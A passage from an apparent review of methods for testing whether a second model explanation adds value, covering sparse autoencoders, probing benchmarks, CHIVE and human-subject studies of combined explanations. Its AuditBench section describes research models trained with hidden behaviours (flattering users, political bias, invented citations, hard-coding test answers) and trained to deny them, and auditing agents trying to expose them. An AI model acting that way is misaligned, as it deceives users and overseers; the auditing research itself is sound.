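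Leask and colleagues also tested SAEs on tasks closer to what researchers want to use them for. In one, a simple classifier had to detect a property of a text, such as its language, from a single SAE feature. Across eight datasets, larger SAEs were better on some and worse on others. In another, they switched off the features related to one concept and checked whether the model's information about other concepts survived. Scores on this task tended to get worse as SAEs got larger, even though reconstruction improved with each increase in size. They recommend trying several sizes on the task at hand.

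### Describing what activates a feature and what it does

A researcher can also take a single feature and test whether a second description of it adds to the first. The usual way to describe a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most and have a language model describe what they have in common. This leaves out how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about business and competition but makes words about war more likely. Together, these two facts suggest that the feature represents phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would suggest alone.

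They obtained output descriptions with two methods. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into words, to list the words that the feature promotes. The second strengthens the feature while the model reads random texts, and records which words become more likely. In both cases, a language model turns the words into a description.

Each description had to pass two tests:

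- **Input test:** a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate it more on average.
- **Output test:** the target model writes texts with the feature strengthened, and other texts with each of two random features strengthened. A language model then has to pick the set that matches the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

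Input descriptions usually did better on the input test and output descriptions on the output test. Combining them did better than either alone on both tests, and for Gemma-2 it raised the pass rates by 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single method. For one group of Gemma-2 features, input descriptions passed the input test about 57% of the time. Adding the list of promoted words raised this to 67%, so knowing what a feature does helped to predict what activates it.

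Some of that gain may come from the added length. A feature counts as active on a sentence if any word in the sentence activates it, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions give a language model more chances to use such a word. Adding a second list of the same length from an unrelated feature would control for this, as shuffled explanations do in tests with trained predictors.

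The gain also depends on how good the first description is. For individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ordinary input descriptions passed the input test 85.6% of the time and the best combination passed 87.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Another research group had produced several input descriptions of each neuron and kept the best one. Those passed 89.8% of the time, more than any combination, so on this test improving the first description helped more than adding a second one of a different kind.

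How the researcher combines the two explanations also affects the score. Giving all the raw evidence to one language model worked best for the input test, and placing the finished descriptions side by side worked best for the output test. Having a language model summarise the descriptions in one text was worse on both tests. A pair can therefore score low because of the summary.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of input and output descriptions by hand:

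| Relation between the descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

About two-fifths of the pairs were largely redundant. The researchers included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so this share may differ for features that are harder to describe.

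Output descriptions can be most useful for features that the first method cannot describe. Some features are "dead", meaning that no text in a large collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output descriptions and word lists to generate about 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 dead features in Gemma-2. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in another part of the model. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one word from the list, so the lists contributed more than the written descriptions.

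### The quiver of arrows

Better descriptions of features are not yet a practical benefit. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes predict properties of texts better from SAE features than from the activations themselves. An SAE adds no information to the activations, but it might make their information easier to use, especially when the probe has few training examples.

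They call their test the "quiver of arrows". A researcher's existing methods are arrows in a quiver, and the question is whether one more arrow improves the results:

1. Train every method on the training data.
2. Score each one on separate validation data and choose the best.
3. Record the chosen method's score on test data that played no part in the choice.
4. Add the new tool to the collection and repeat the first three steps.

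If P is the set of existing methods and best(P) is the one with the highest validation score, then

added value = test score of best(P with the new tool) − test score of best(P)

Each score is an AUC, the probability that a method scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.89. A researcher who chooses the method with the higher validation AUC will switch from logistic regression to the SAE probe once it is available, and their test AUC will fall from 0.90 to 0.89. The SAE probe's added value is therefore −0.01. If the researcher chose on the test data instead, they would keep logistic regression whenever the SAE probe did worse, so the measured added value could never be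 negative.

Taking the higher of two test scores would also make a second tool appear to help when it doesn't. If two tools are equally good and the test score of each has an independent random error of 0.01, the higher score will be about 0.006 too high on average. Testing on more datasets doesn't remove this bias, because it always favours the larger collection of tools.

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets, covering properties such as whether a headline made the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. The existing methods were five standard kinds of classifier trained on activations from Gemma-2-9B. With plenty of data, the SAE probes scored highest in validation on 14 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. When data were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other, researchers would have chosen an SAE probe for up to 40 datasets, but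 the average test score still didn't improve.

The procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. This condition isn't met when some training labels are wrong or when the test texts are of a different kind, so for these cases Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better when labels were wrong and often did worse on unfamiliar texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English texts, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 in French texts.

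Having several SAE probes in the collection is a slight disadvantage, since each is another chance to choose a method that did well on the validation data by luck. But Kantamneni and colleagues admit that they used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which favours the SAEs. Direct comparisons that didn't use the collection gave the same negative result.

#### A stronger baseline removes half the wins

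An earlier study had reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own probes used only the last word of each text, while the earlier study's probes used every word. When they let the SAE probes use every word, the share of datasets on which an SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still limited to the last word. Adding an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text reduced the share to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had therefore come from using more of the text, which doesn't require an SAE.

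The same thing happened with discoveries. One SAE feature led the researchers to notice that many sentences labelled as grammatical in a well-known dataset were not. Another showed that AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end in a full stop, while human ones tended to end in a space. Both findings were useful, but the researchers reached them again when they went back to logistic regression. People credit a discovery to the tool that led to it first, so a fair measurement has to include a serious attempt with the older tools.

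The quiver can also miss a benefit, because it picks one method for each dataset and never combines information from two. It would therefore give an XOR pair a score of zero. Conditional probing would detect that kind of benefit because it trains one predictor on both sources. A zero from the quiver means only that the new tool is no better as a replacement.

### AuditBench: tools for finding hidden behaviour

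Probing assumes that the researcher knows which property to look for, but in an audit, finding that property is the main task. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and taught them not to admit to it. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third invents citations about AI safety.

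The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each condition it also got at most one extra tool. After its investigation it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool. Chat is the first tool here, so the difference from chat alone is the added value:

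| Tool added to chat | Success rate | Added value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | – |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| User simulation with generated prompts | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Forced openings with generated prompts | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 |
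| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

Text completion has the model continue raw text, user simulation has it write the user's next message, and a forced opening makes it begin its reply with given words. None of these requires access to the model's internals. In the successful versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the answers at once.

Five tools did use the internals: SAEs, two kinds of steering, a method that reads off the words the model is considering partway through its calculation, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained each model to have the hidden behaviour and not to confess it. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had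 received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference in models that had learned it from example conversations. With the stricter training against confessing, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Each group has 14 models, so the gains and losses nearly cancel in the overall average.

Text completion's lead also comes partly from how the models were trained. The tool asks a model to write documents, so it is not surprising that it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and with the stricter method, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

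SAEs did little to raise the agent's average success rate, but they helped it much more with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. In one group of models, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, which had pointed it towards features about AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that used generated prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues never gave the agent two extra tools together, but adding the SAE to either of the tools that reached 15 could have produced at most one more success.

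#### The gap between surfacing evidence and using it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a difference the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap". In the terms used for decisions, the tools had theoretical value but little behavioural value. The researchers give three reasons for the gap.

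Agents often didn't use their tools well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could force the model's opening words, they often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. Generating the prompts automatically solved this problem, which is why the same tools went from being useless to being the best.

Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read the summaries of test conversations questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Their results for two behaviours show the cost:

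| Hidden behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Total | 77 of 128 | 78 of 128 |

The summaries complement chat very well. An agent that kept the better result in each row would have succeeded 101 times. The actual agent used the summaries in place of its own questions, so it lost on one behaviour about what it gained on the other. The totals are therefore almost identical, and an average over these two behaviours would hide what the summaries can add.

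The last reason is that recognising evidence is easier than working out what it means. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE brought up features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are a good clue for anyone who already knows about the cheating. The agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Someone who checks the tool's outputs already knowing the hidden behaviour will therefore overstate what the tool adds for someone who doesn't know it.

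### CHIVE: predicting the effect of an edit

All of AuditBench's hidden behaviours are artificial. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a system called CHIVE to test tools on behaviours that models show without special training. CHIVE searches a model's answers to real users for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes.

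In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function randomNum(max, min) and wrongly described the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error. Each such experiment gives a question with a known answer, namely whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 points and as ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15.

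The receiver was another language model, which had to give the probability that each edit would matter. It always had the transcript, so the transcript is the first explanation. The second came from one of three tools that read activations: activation oracles, SAEs, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text. The predictor could consult its tool up to five times. These are the AUCs on 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B:

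| Predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Karvonen and colleagues found no gain when they varied the number of consultations and the amount of output, or when they left Claude Fable 5 to optimise the prompts and settings overnight. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

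The tools did influence the predictors' answers. With Opus 4.8 as the predictor, each tool reversed the model's yes-or-no answer on about 8% to 16% of questions. For the natural-language autoencoder, more than four-fifths of these reversals were to "the edit won't matter". Accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did, so the average changed little.

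Some of the reversals were justified. Gemma had explained an odd expression in a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the predictor had to judge whether it would still do so without the surrounding code. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned only preventing optimisation, which suggested a memorised association, and the predictor correctly reversed its prediction. In another case, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default settings of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

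#### Clues that repeat the transcript

To find out why the tools didn't help, Karvonen and colleagues examined the autoencoder's descriptions for a subset of 952 questions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour. But they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

Weaker clues were common. A language model that wasn't shown the answers found at least one description supporting the proposed cause for 47% of the effective edits and 30% of the ineffective ones. The clues alone predicted the answers with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript. Adding the clues to the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001. A test without the transcript as a baseline would therefore have made the tool look useful.

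### Why the two settings may differ

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with audits of specially trained models, where the same kinds of tools have clearly helped. They think this is because a planted behaviour leaves traces in the activations that have no source in the prompt. For example, when a model has been trained to keep a secret word, one successful strategy is to list the concepts that are active when it starts to reply and pick out those that appear nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so the tool can only point to what the predictor has already read.

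The two tasks also differ in what the receiver has to find out. The agent in AuditBench has to find out what the behaviour is, so even a vague hint about AI regulation can suggest new questions to ask the model. The predictor in CHIVE is given the behaviour and a possible cause, and only has to determine whether they are connected. It isn't allowed to run the model, because that would give away the answer.

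But the contrast is smaller than it first appears. In AuditBench, the tools that read or changed activations helped on average in only one of the four groups of models, and SAEs provided little benefit in any group. CHIVE's design also favours the transcript, because it includes only behaviours that a clear edit to the prompt can explain, so the evidence is nearly always in the text. Its result is weaker evidence about causes that leave no sign in the text, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that someone is testing it.

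Even if these tools are meant for suggesting explanations rather than checking them, their suggestions can be compared with what a language model guesses from the behaviour alone. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model included the published explanation among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are few, and people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. But the comparison is easy to run, and the guesses can serve as the first explanation that any tool for suggesting explanations should improve on.

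## Testing with people whether two explanations beat one

In CHIVE and many of the other tests so far, the receiver was a program. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanations altogether. If the model doesn't use either explanation, the second will seem to add nothing, even if it would help a person. An evaluator who wants to know how much a second explanation helps people therefore has to test it with them.

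### Four groups and three claims

The basic experiment assigns people at random to four groups. One group sees no explanation, one sees only the first, one sees only the second, and one sees both. Everyone then predicts the model's outputs on the same cases. Suppose the average accuracies are as follows:

| Group | Symbol | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | S₀ | 50% |
| First only | S₁ | 60% |
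| Second only | S₂ | 70% |
| Both | S₁₂ | 68% |

"Two explanations beat one" could then mean any of three things:

| Claim | Condition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Both beat the first | S₁₂ > S₁ | True: 68 > 60 |
| Both beat the better single explanation | S₁₂ > S₁ and S₁₂ > S₂ | False: 68 < 70 |
| Both exceed the sum of the separate gains | S₁₂ − S₀ > (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₀) | False: 18 < 10 + 20 |

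The second explanation has an added value of 8 points here, but the evaluator should replace the first explanation with it instead of showing both. The evaluator can learn this only from the group that sees the second explanation alone. The house-price experiment had no group that saw only highlights, so it could test only whether SHAP with highlights beat SHAP alone.

Showing two explanations together can be worthwhile even if they add no more than the sum of their separate gains. For the loan officer with 20 forms, the attribution alone added 3 correct answers, the counterfactual alone added 6, and the two together added 7. That is less than the sum of 9, but still one more than the counterfactual alone.

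If two explanations together improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains, this suggests that people get something from the combination itself. But the test depends on the scale. If each explanation alone raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, the pair would have to raise it above 110%, which is impossible. And if one explanation is misleading, a pair can pass the test but help less than the other explanation alone. With separate gains of −10 and +10 points, a joint gain of 5 points exceeds the sum of zero but is less than the 10 points people would gain from the helpful explanation alone.

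### A composite of four methods

An early direct test came from Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They compared four explanation methods with a composite of all four, on the hypothesis that the methods would complement each other because they work in such different ways. Besides LIME, the methods were:

- Anchor, which gives a rule under which the prediction would very probably stay the same.
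- Prototype, which shows the most similar case from a set the model has learned, and the features behind the similarity.
- Decision Boundary, which edits the input step by step until the prediction changes.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a neural network that judged whether movie reviews were positive, and others with one that used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. Several students took part twice, with new data and a new method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

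Each test used two methods to measure simulatability, which is how well someone can predict the model's outputs. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this once without explanations and once with explanations of the original output.

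The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students received the explanations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Average accuracy beforehand was 62.7% on text and 70.7% on tabular data.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (−8.6 to 10.6) | +11.25 (2.4 to 20.1) |
| Anchor | +1.71 (−7.7 to 11.1) | +5.01 (−3.6 to 13.6) |
| Prototype | +3.68 (−6.0 to 13.4) | +1.68 (−8.4 to 11.8) |
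| Decision Boundary | −1.93 (−15.2 to 11.3) | +5.27 (−4.8 to 15.4) |
| Composite | +3.80 (−7.3 to 14.9) | +0.33 (−10.0 to 10.6) |

The composite had no clear effect on text (p = 0.486) or tabular data (p = 0.952). The only significant result in the table was for LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014). Yet students gave the composite the second-highest average rating for both kinds of data, just behind LIME.

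The composite raised accuracy by 7.36 points in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.122) and lowered it by 2.07 points in forward simulation (p = 0.618). This difference could be chance, but memory could also explain it, because students in forward simulation could not look back at the explained examples while predicting. Some found it hard to retain what they had learned, and the composite gave them four explanations for each of the 16 examples.

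The design differs from the four-group experiment. Each student served as their own no-explanation group, and no one repeated the predictions without explanations, so practice may account for part of any change. Practice should affect all five methods about equally, so it matters less when comparing them. Hase and Bansal also shortened the Decision Boundary explanations and retrained the prototype model for the composite, so the composite's parts weren't identical to the explanations that other students saw alone.

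### Statistical power and null results

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real effect of a given size. The interval for the composite on tabular data implies a standard error of about 5.3 points. If the composite's true gain were 5 points, an experiment this precise would find a significant result only about 16% of the time. To reach the usual target of 80% power, the experiment would need a true gain of about 15 points. Detecting a 5-point gain with the same power would take almost nine times as much data.

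The 2,166 responses make the experiment seem larger than it was, because answers from the same student are related. Hase and Bansal accounted for this when calculating their intervals, which is one reason the intervals are so wide. They assigned students to single methods until each combination of method and dataset had at least three complete tests, then gave the remaining students the composite.

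Testing whether the composite was better than LIME alone requires comparing their changes directly. On tabular data, the composite's change was 10.9 points lower than LIME's. If the two groups are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −24 to +3 points. A large gain over LIME therefore looks unlikely, but the composite could have been about as good as LIME or much worse. LIME's figure is probably too high, because it is the largest of ten. If none of the methods had an effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower about 13% of the time.

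An evaluator can work out in advance how many people a comparison needs. For 80% power in a two-group comparison, the number per group is roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of participants' accuracies and δ is the smallest gain worth detecting. If σ is 15 points and δ is 5, each group needs about 140 people, or 280 in total to test whether both explanations beat the first. Testing whether the pair exceeds the sum by 5 points takes about 280 people in each of four groups, or more than 1,100 in all, because that calculation combines the sampling errors of four averages instead of two.

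A null result is therefore weak evidence that a second explanation is redundant. Participants may have found two explanations overwhelming or misread the scope of one, or the experiment may have been too small. To support a claim of redundancy, the evaluator should decide beforehand what gain would be too small to matter, such as 3 points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. The composite's intervals extend to 10.6 and 14.9 points, so they would not meet that threshold. Even a narrow interval around zero shows only that people gained nothing, and conditional probing can then help determine whether there was anything new for them to use.

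### Explaining what an agent wants

Some of the clearest four-group experiments concern reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without AI training watched an agent play a simple war game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent's tank would attack, then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's calculations. Another saw reward bars, which show how many points of each type the agent expects from each action. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

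People with both explanations scored significantly higher than people with neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues then compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't (p = 0.012), and did the same for saliency maps (p = 0.086). They suggest that each explanation had its own strengths.

These comparisons don't establish that, because each one includes the group that saw both explanations. If that group scored 60 and the other three groups scored 40, people with reward bars would average 50 and people without them 40. The averages for saliency maps would be the same, although neither explanation helps by itself. The researchers also report no test of both explanations against reward bars alone, so the study doesn't show whether the pair beat the better single explanation.

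What participants wrote is better evidence that the two explanations have different strengths. Eight participants noticed that the agent was unreasonably afraid of harming its allies, and all eight had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps. This second result is weaker evidence because about half of all participants had saliency maps.

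Showing people both explanations also had drawbacks. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the least accurate predictions and the group with neither made the most accurate. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, versus 10 times for the other three groups combined. At one decision, participants without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some with both tried to weigh everything they had seen.

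*Mental Models of Mere Mortals* (2020), the researchers' longer account, reports that people with both explanations could view four rows of saliency maps, while people with saliency maps alone had one row. The combined condition therefore offered more than the two separate explanations put together. The researchers also randomised whole sessions of one to six people instead of individuals, so there were 55 independent assignments, not 124. Their tests treated participants as independent, so the true p-values are probably somewhat larger than those reported.

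#### A pair that beat both of its parts

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, provide stronger evidence for a pair. Their agents drove a simulated car on a highway, and participants had to work out what each agent cared about most, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. One explanation was a video of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. The other was a set of reward bars. All four groups saw selected scenes of the agents driving:

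| Group | People | Correct answers | Satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 27 | 31% | 5.40 |
| Alternative outcomes | 30 | 42% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 31 | 45% | 5.06 |
| Both | 27 | 64% | 5.29 |

The group with both explanations did significantly better than each group with one (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and beat the better of those groups by 19 points. The two explanations together raised scores by 33 points, while their separate gains of 11 and 14 points add up to 25. Amitai and colleagues did not test whether the extra 8 points were statistically significant. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of that excess would be about 7.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

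Part of the pair's advantage may also come from its reward bars, which seem to have covered both the chosen action and the alternative, while the bars shown on their own covered only the chosen action. A fairer comparison would give both sets of bars to the group that sees only reward bars.

In a second experiment, 49 people used all three kinds of explanation and scored 40% with the videos, 48% with the bars and 63% with both. This agrees with the first experiment, but the combined display always came last, so participants had the most practice by then.

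An earlier study by Septon, Amir and other colleagues, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), found that two explanations together did not beat the better one alone. It showed people either random moments of an agent's behaviour or moments a method had chosen as the most important, with or without reward bars. The study tested 127 people on the highway task and 159 on the game Pacman. Reward bars helped in both, but among people who had the bars, seeing important moments instead of random ones made no significant difference.

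The null result may be due to missing video rather than to the reward bars. Groups without the bars watched short videos of the chosen moments, but groups with the bars saw only still images. They therefore missed the events before and after each moment, which might have been the most useful part of the other explanation. In the later experiment, people with both explanations kept the video, and that pair succeeded. This doesn't prove that the missing videos caused the earlier failure, since the two studies also used different explanations.

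### A hybrid dashboard for improving a model

Two explanations together can help people perform a task better without improving their understanding. *EXMOS* (2024) tested this with 70 people with experience caring for diabetes patients. They had 15 minutes to make a diabetes prediction model more accurate by changing its training data, for example by leaving out a variable or removing implausible values. One dashboard explained the data, including its distributions and quality problems. Another explained the model through the overall importance of its features and its main rules. A hybrid combined the two.

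| Outcome | Data-centred (25 people) | Model-centred (27 people) | Hybrid (18 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the model | 59% | 40% | 89% |
| Hybrid's final accuracy compared with this group | Higher (p = 0.004) | Higher (p = 0.001) | – |
| Hybrid's task load compared with this group | Higher (p = 0.004) | Higher (p = 0.0007) | – |

The two lower percentages in the first row may be swapped, because 40% fits 10 of 25 people and 59% fits 16 of 27. The hybrid group beat both of the other groups either way.

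The hybrid therefore beat the better single explanation on this task. The three groups did not differ significantly on a test of how the system worked (p = 0.67), in how well they felt they understood it (p = 0.85) or in trust (p = 0.85). The researchers infer that the extra workload did not harm understanding or trust, but with 18 to 27 people per group, they could have missed a moderate harm or benefit.

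Dropout may also have favoured the hybrid. The researchers assigned 92 people at random and excluded 22 who did not complete the task or answer every question. If the original groups were about equal, the hybrid group lost about 13 people and the other two about 6 and 4. People who finished the task with the hybrid, the most demanding dashboard, may have been more capable or more motivated than average. An analysis that kept everyone in their assigned group and counted unfinished tasks as failures would give a more cautious estimate.

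Because the study had no group without explanations, it can't show whether either dashboard alone was better than none, or whether the hybrid's gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains.

### Combinations without a fair comparison

Other studies recommend combining explanations but lack the comparison groups needed to test whether it helps. In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a system that answers questions about a language model with different kinds of explanation. In their simulation test, six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, predicted the model's output on a text. They received explanations one at a time in random order and stopped when they felt ready to answer, on average after about four.

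| Explanation | Accuracy in cases where people used it | Accuracy where they found it helpful | Found helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 95% | 100% | 68% |
| Important words | 91% | 93% | 83% |
| Important sentences | 90% | 94% | 60% |
| Similar examples | 88% | 88% | 62% |
| Counterfactual | 85% | 80% | 25% |
| Adversarial example (an edit meant to fool the model) | 84% | 86% | 56% |

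Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people predict the model more reliably from a dialogue than from a single explanation, but the table can't show this. Each row is labeled with one explanation, but participants had usually seen several others by the time they answered, so one correct answer could count in four rows. The study doesn't report accuracy separately for people who had only one explanation. Participants also chose when to stop, so even comparing short and long dialogues would mix the effect of more explanations with the difficulty of the case. Some of the percentages come from very few cases, and the 80% for helpful counterfactuals may be four correct answers out of five.

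Two larger recent studies included groups that saw one explanation but no group that saw two. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people judge loan applications with no AI, with the AI's advice alone, or with that advice and one of four styles of explanation. Counterfactual explanations seemed harder to understand than the other styles but improved overall accuracy. Cau and Spano recommend combining styles so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, but they did not test a combination.

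*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and Festor, 2026) compared no explanation, feature importance, ordinary counterfactuals, and counterfactuals that give a range of values instead of a single one. The counterfactuals with ranges increased understanding the most. We still don't know whether feature importance would add anything to them, which one extra condition could have tested.

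### Equal time and equal amounts

People with two explanations usually spend longer on the task, and the extra time might help them even if the second explanation doesn't. Hase and Bansal let students read at their own pace but note that an evaluator could control the time instead. *EXMOS* gave every group the same 15 minutes.

The time people have determines what the experiment tests. Suppose people need two minutes to read each explanation. If everyone has two minutes in total, the experiment tests whether the second explanation is worth taking time away from the first. If the group with both explanations has four minutes, it tests what the second adds when people have time to read both. The group with only the first explanation should then also have four minutes, because otherwise the evaluator can't separate the effect of the second explanation from the effect of the extra time.

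The amount of material should also be equal. When Sun compared types of explanation, automated receivers got the same number of distinct words from each. An evaluator working with people could compare six features from one attribution with three features from each of two attributions. This would test whether adding a second explanation helps more than lengthening the first.

Repeating the first explanation in a new format can also fill the extra space. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted the settings of a virtual egg cooker with the help of an AI's recommendations. Explaining the recommendations improved their results, but a bar chart, a list of rules and a text with essentially the same information worked about equally well. A group given only the first explanation could therefore be shown it as both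 a chart and a text. If a group with two different explanations does better, the length of the display is unlikely to be the reason.

### Order of presentation

If a product will always show the attribution before the counterfactual, the evaluator should test them in that order. If the order is undecided, the evaluator should show the attribution first to half of the people who get both explanations, and the counterfactual first to the other half. If the same people use single and combined explanations, the evaluator should not always show the combined display last, as the second experiment by Amitai and colleagues did.

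Showing explanations one after another may also have a different effect from showing them together. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) assigned 20 people to analyse three explanations either in sequence or all at once. Both groups had all three, so this design can compare ways of presenting them but can't measure what any one of them adds. The study measured usability and satisfaction, and with ten people per group it could detect only large differences.

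### Separate test items

People, like trained predictors, should be tested on cases other than the ones explained. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested people on the explained cases. The same problem affects the study by Feldhus and colleagues, where the system wrote its reasons after seeing the model's output. Anyone who reads that a text contains several insults can guess that the model called it offensive, so the 95% accuracy for written reasons may have little to do with understanding the model.

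Several designs avoid this:

- *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) used all four combinations of saliency maps and classification scores, and showed them only beside example images, never beside the image that participants had to judge.
- *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave people 20 practice cases with the AI's answers, then 20 test cases without them.
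- *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also asked people to change one attribute so that the AI's prediction would change.

The choice of test cases matters too. If a model is right 90% of the time, people can predict its answers well by working out the correct answer and ignoring both explanations. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. *Rules or Weights?* selected cases so that the AI gave each answer half the time, which stops people from succeeding by always guessing the more common one.

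### Ratings and performance

People can rate an explanation higher or lower than its effect on their accuracy warrants. Hase and Bansal's students rated the composite highly, although it had no clear effect on their accuracy. In the second experiment by Amitai and colleagues, 26 of 49 participants ranked the combined display last although they did best with it, and one called it too confusing. In their first experiment, the group that saw only the driving scenes had the highest satisfaction and the lowest accuracy.

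Hase and Bansal also checked whether students were more often right on items whose explanations they had rated highly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. These intervals are consistent with a weak relationship, but ratings that predict accuracy this imprecisely can't replace a test of performance.

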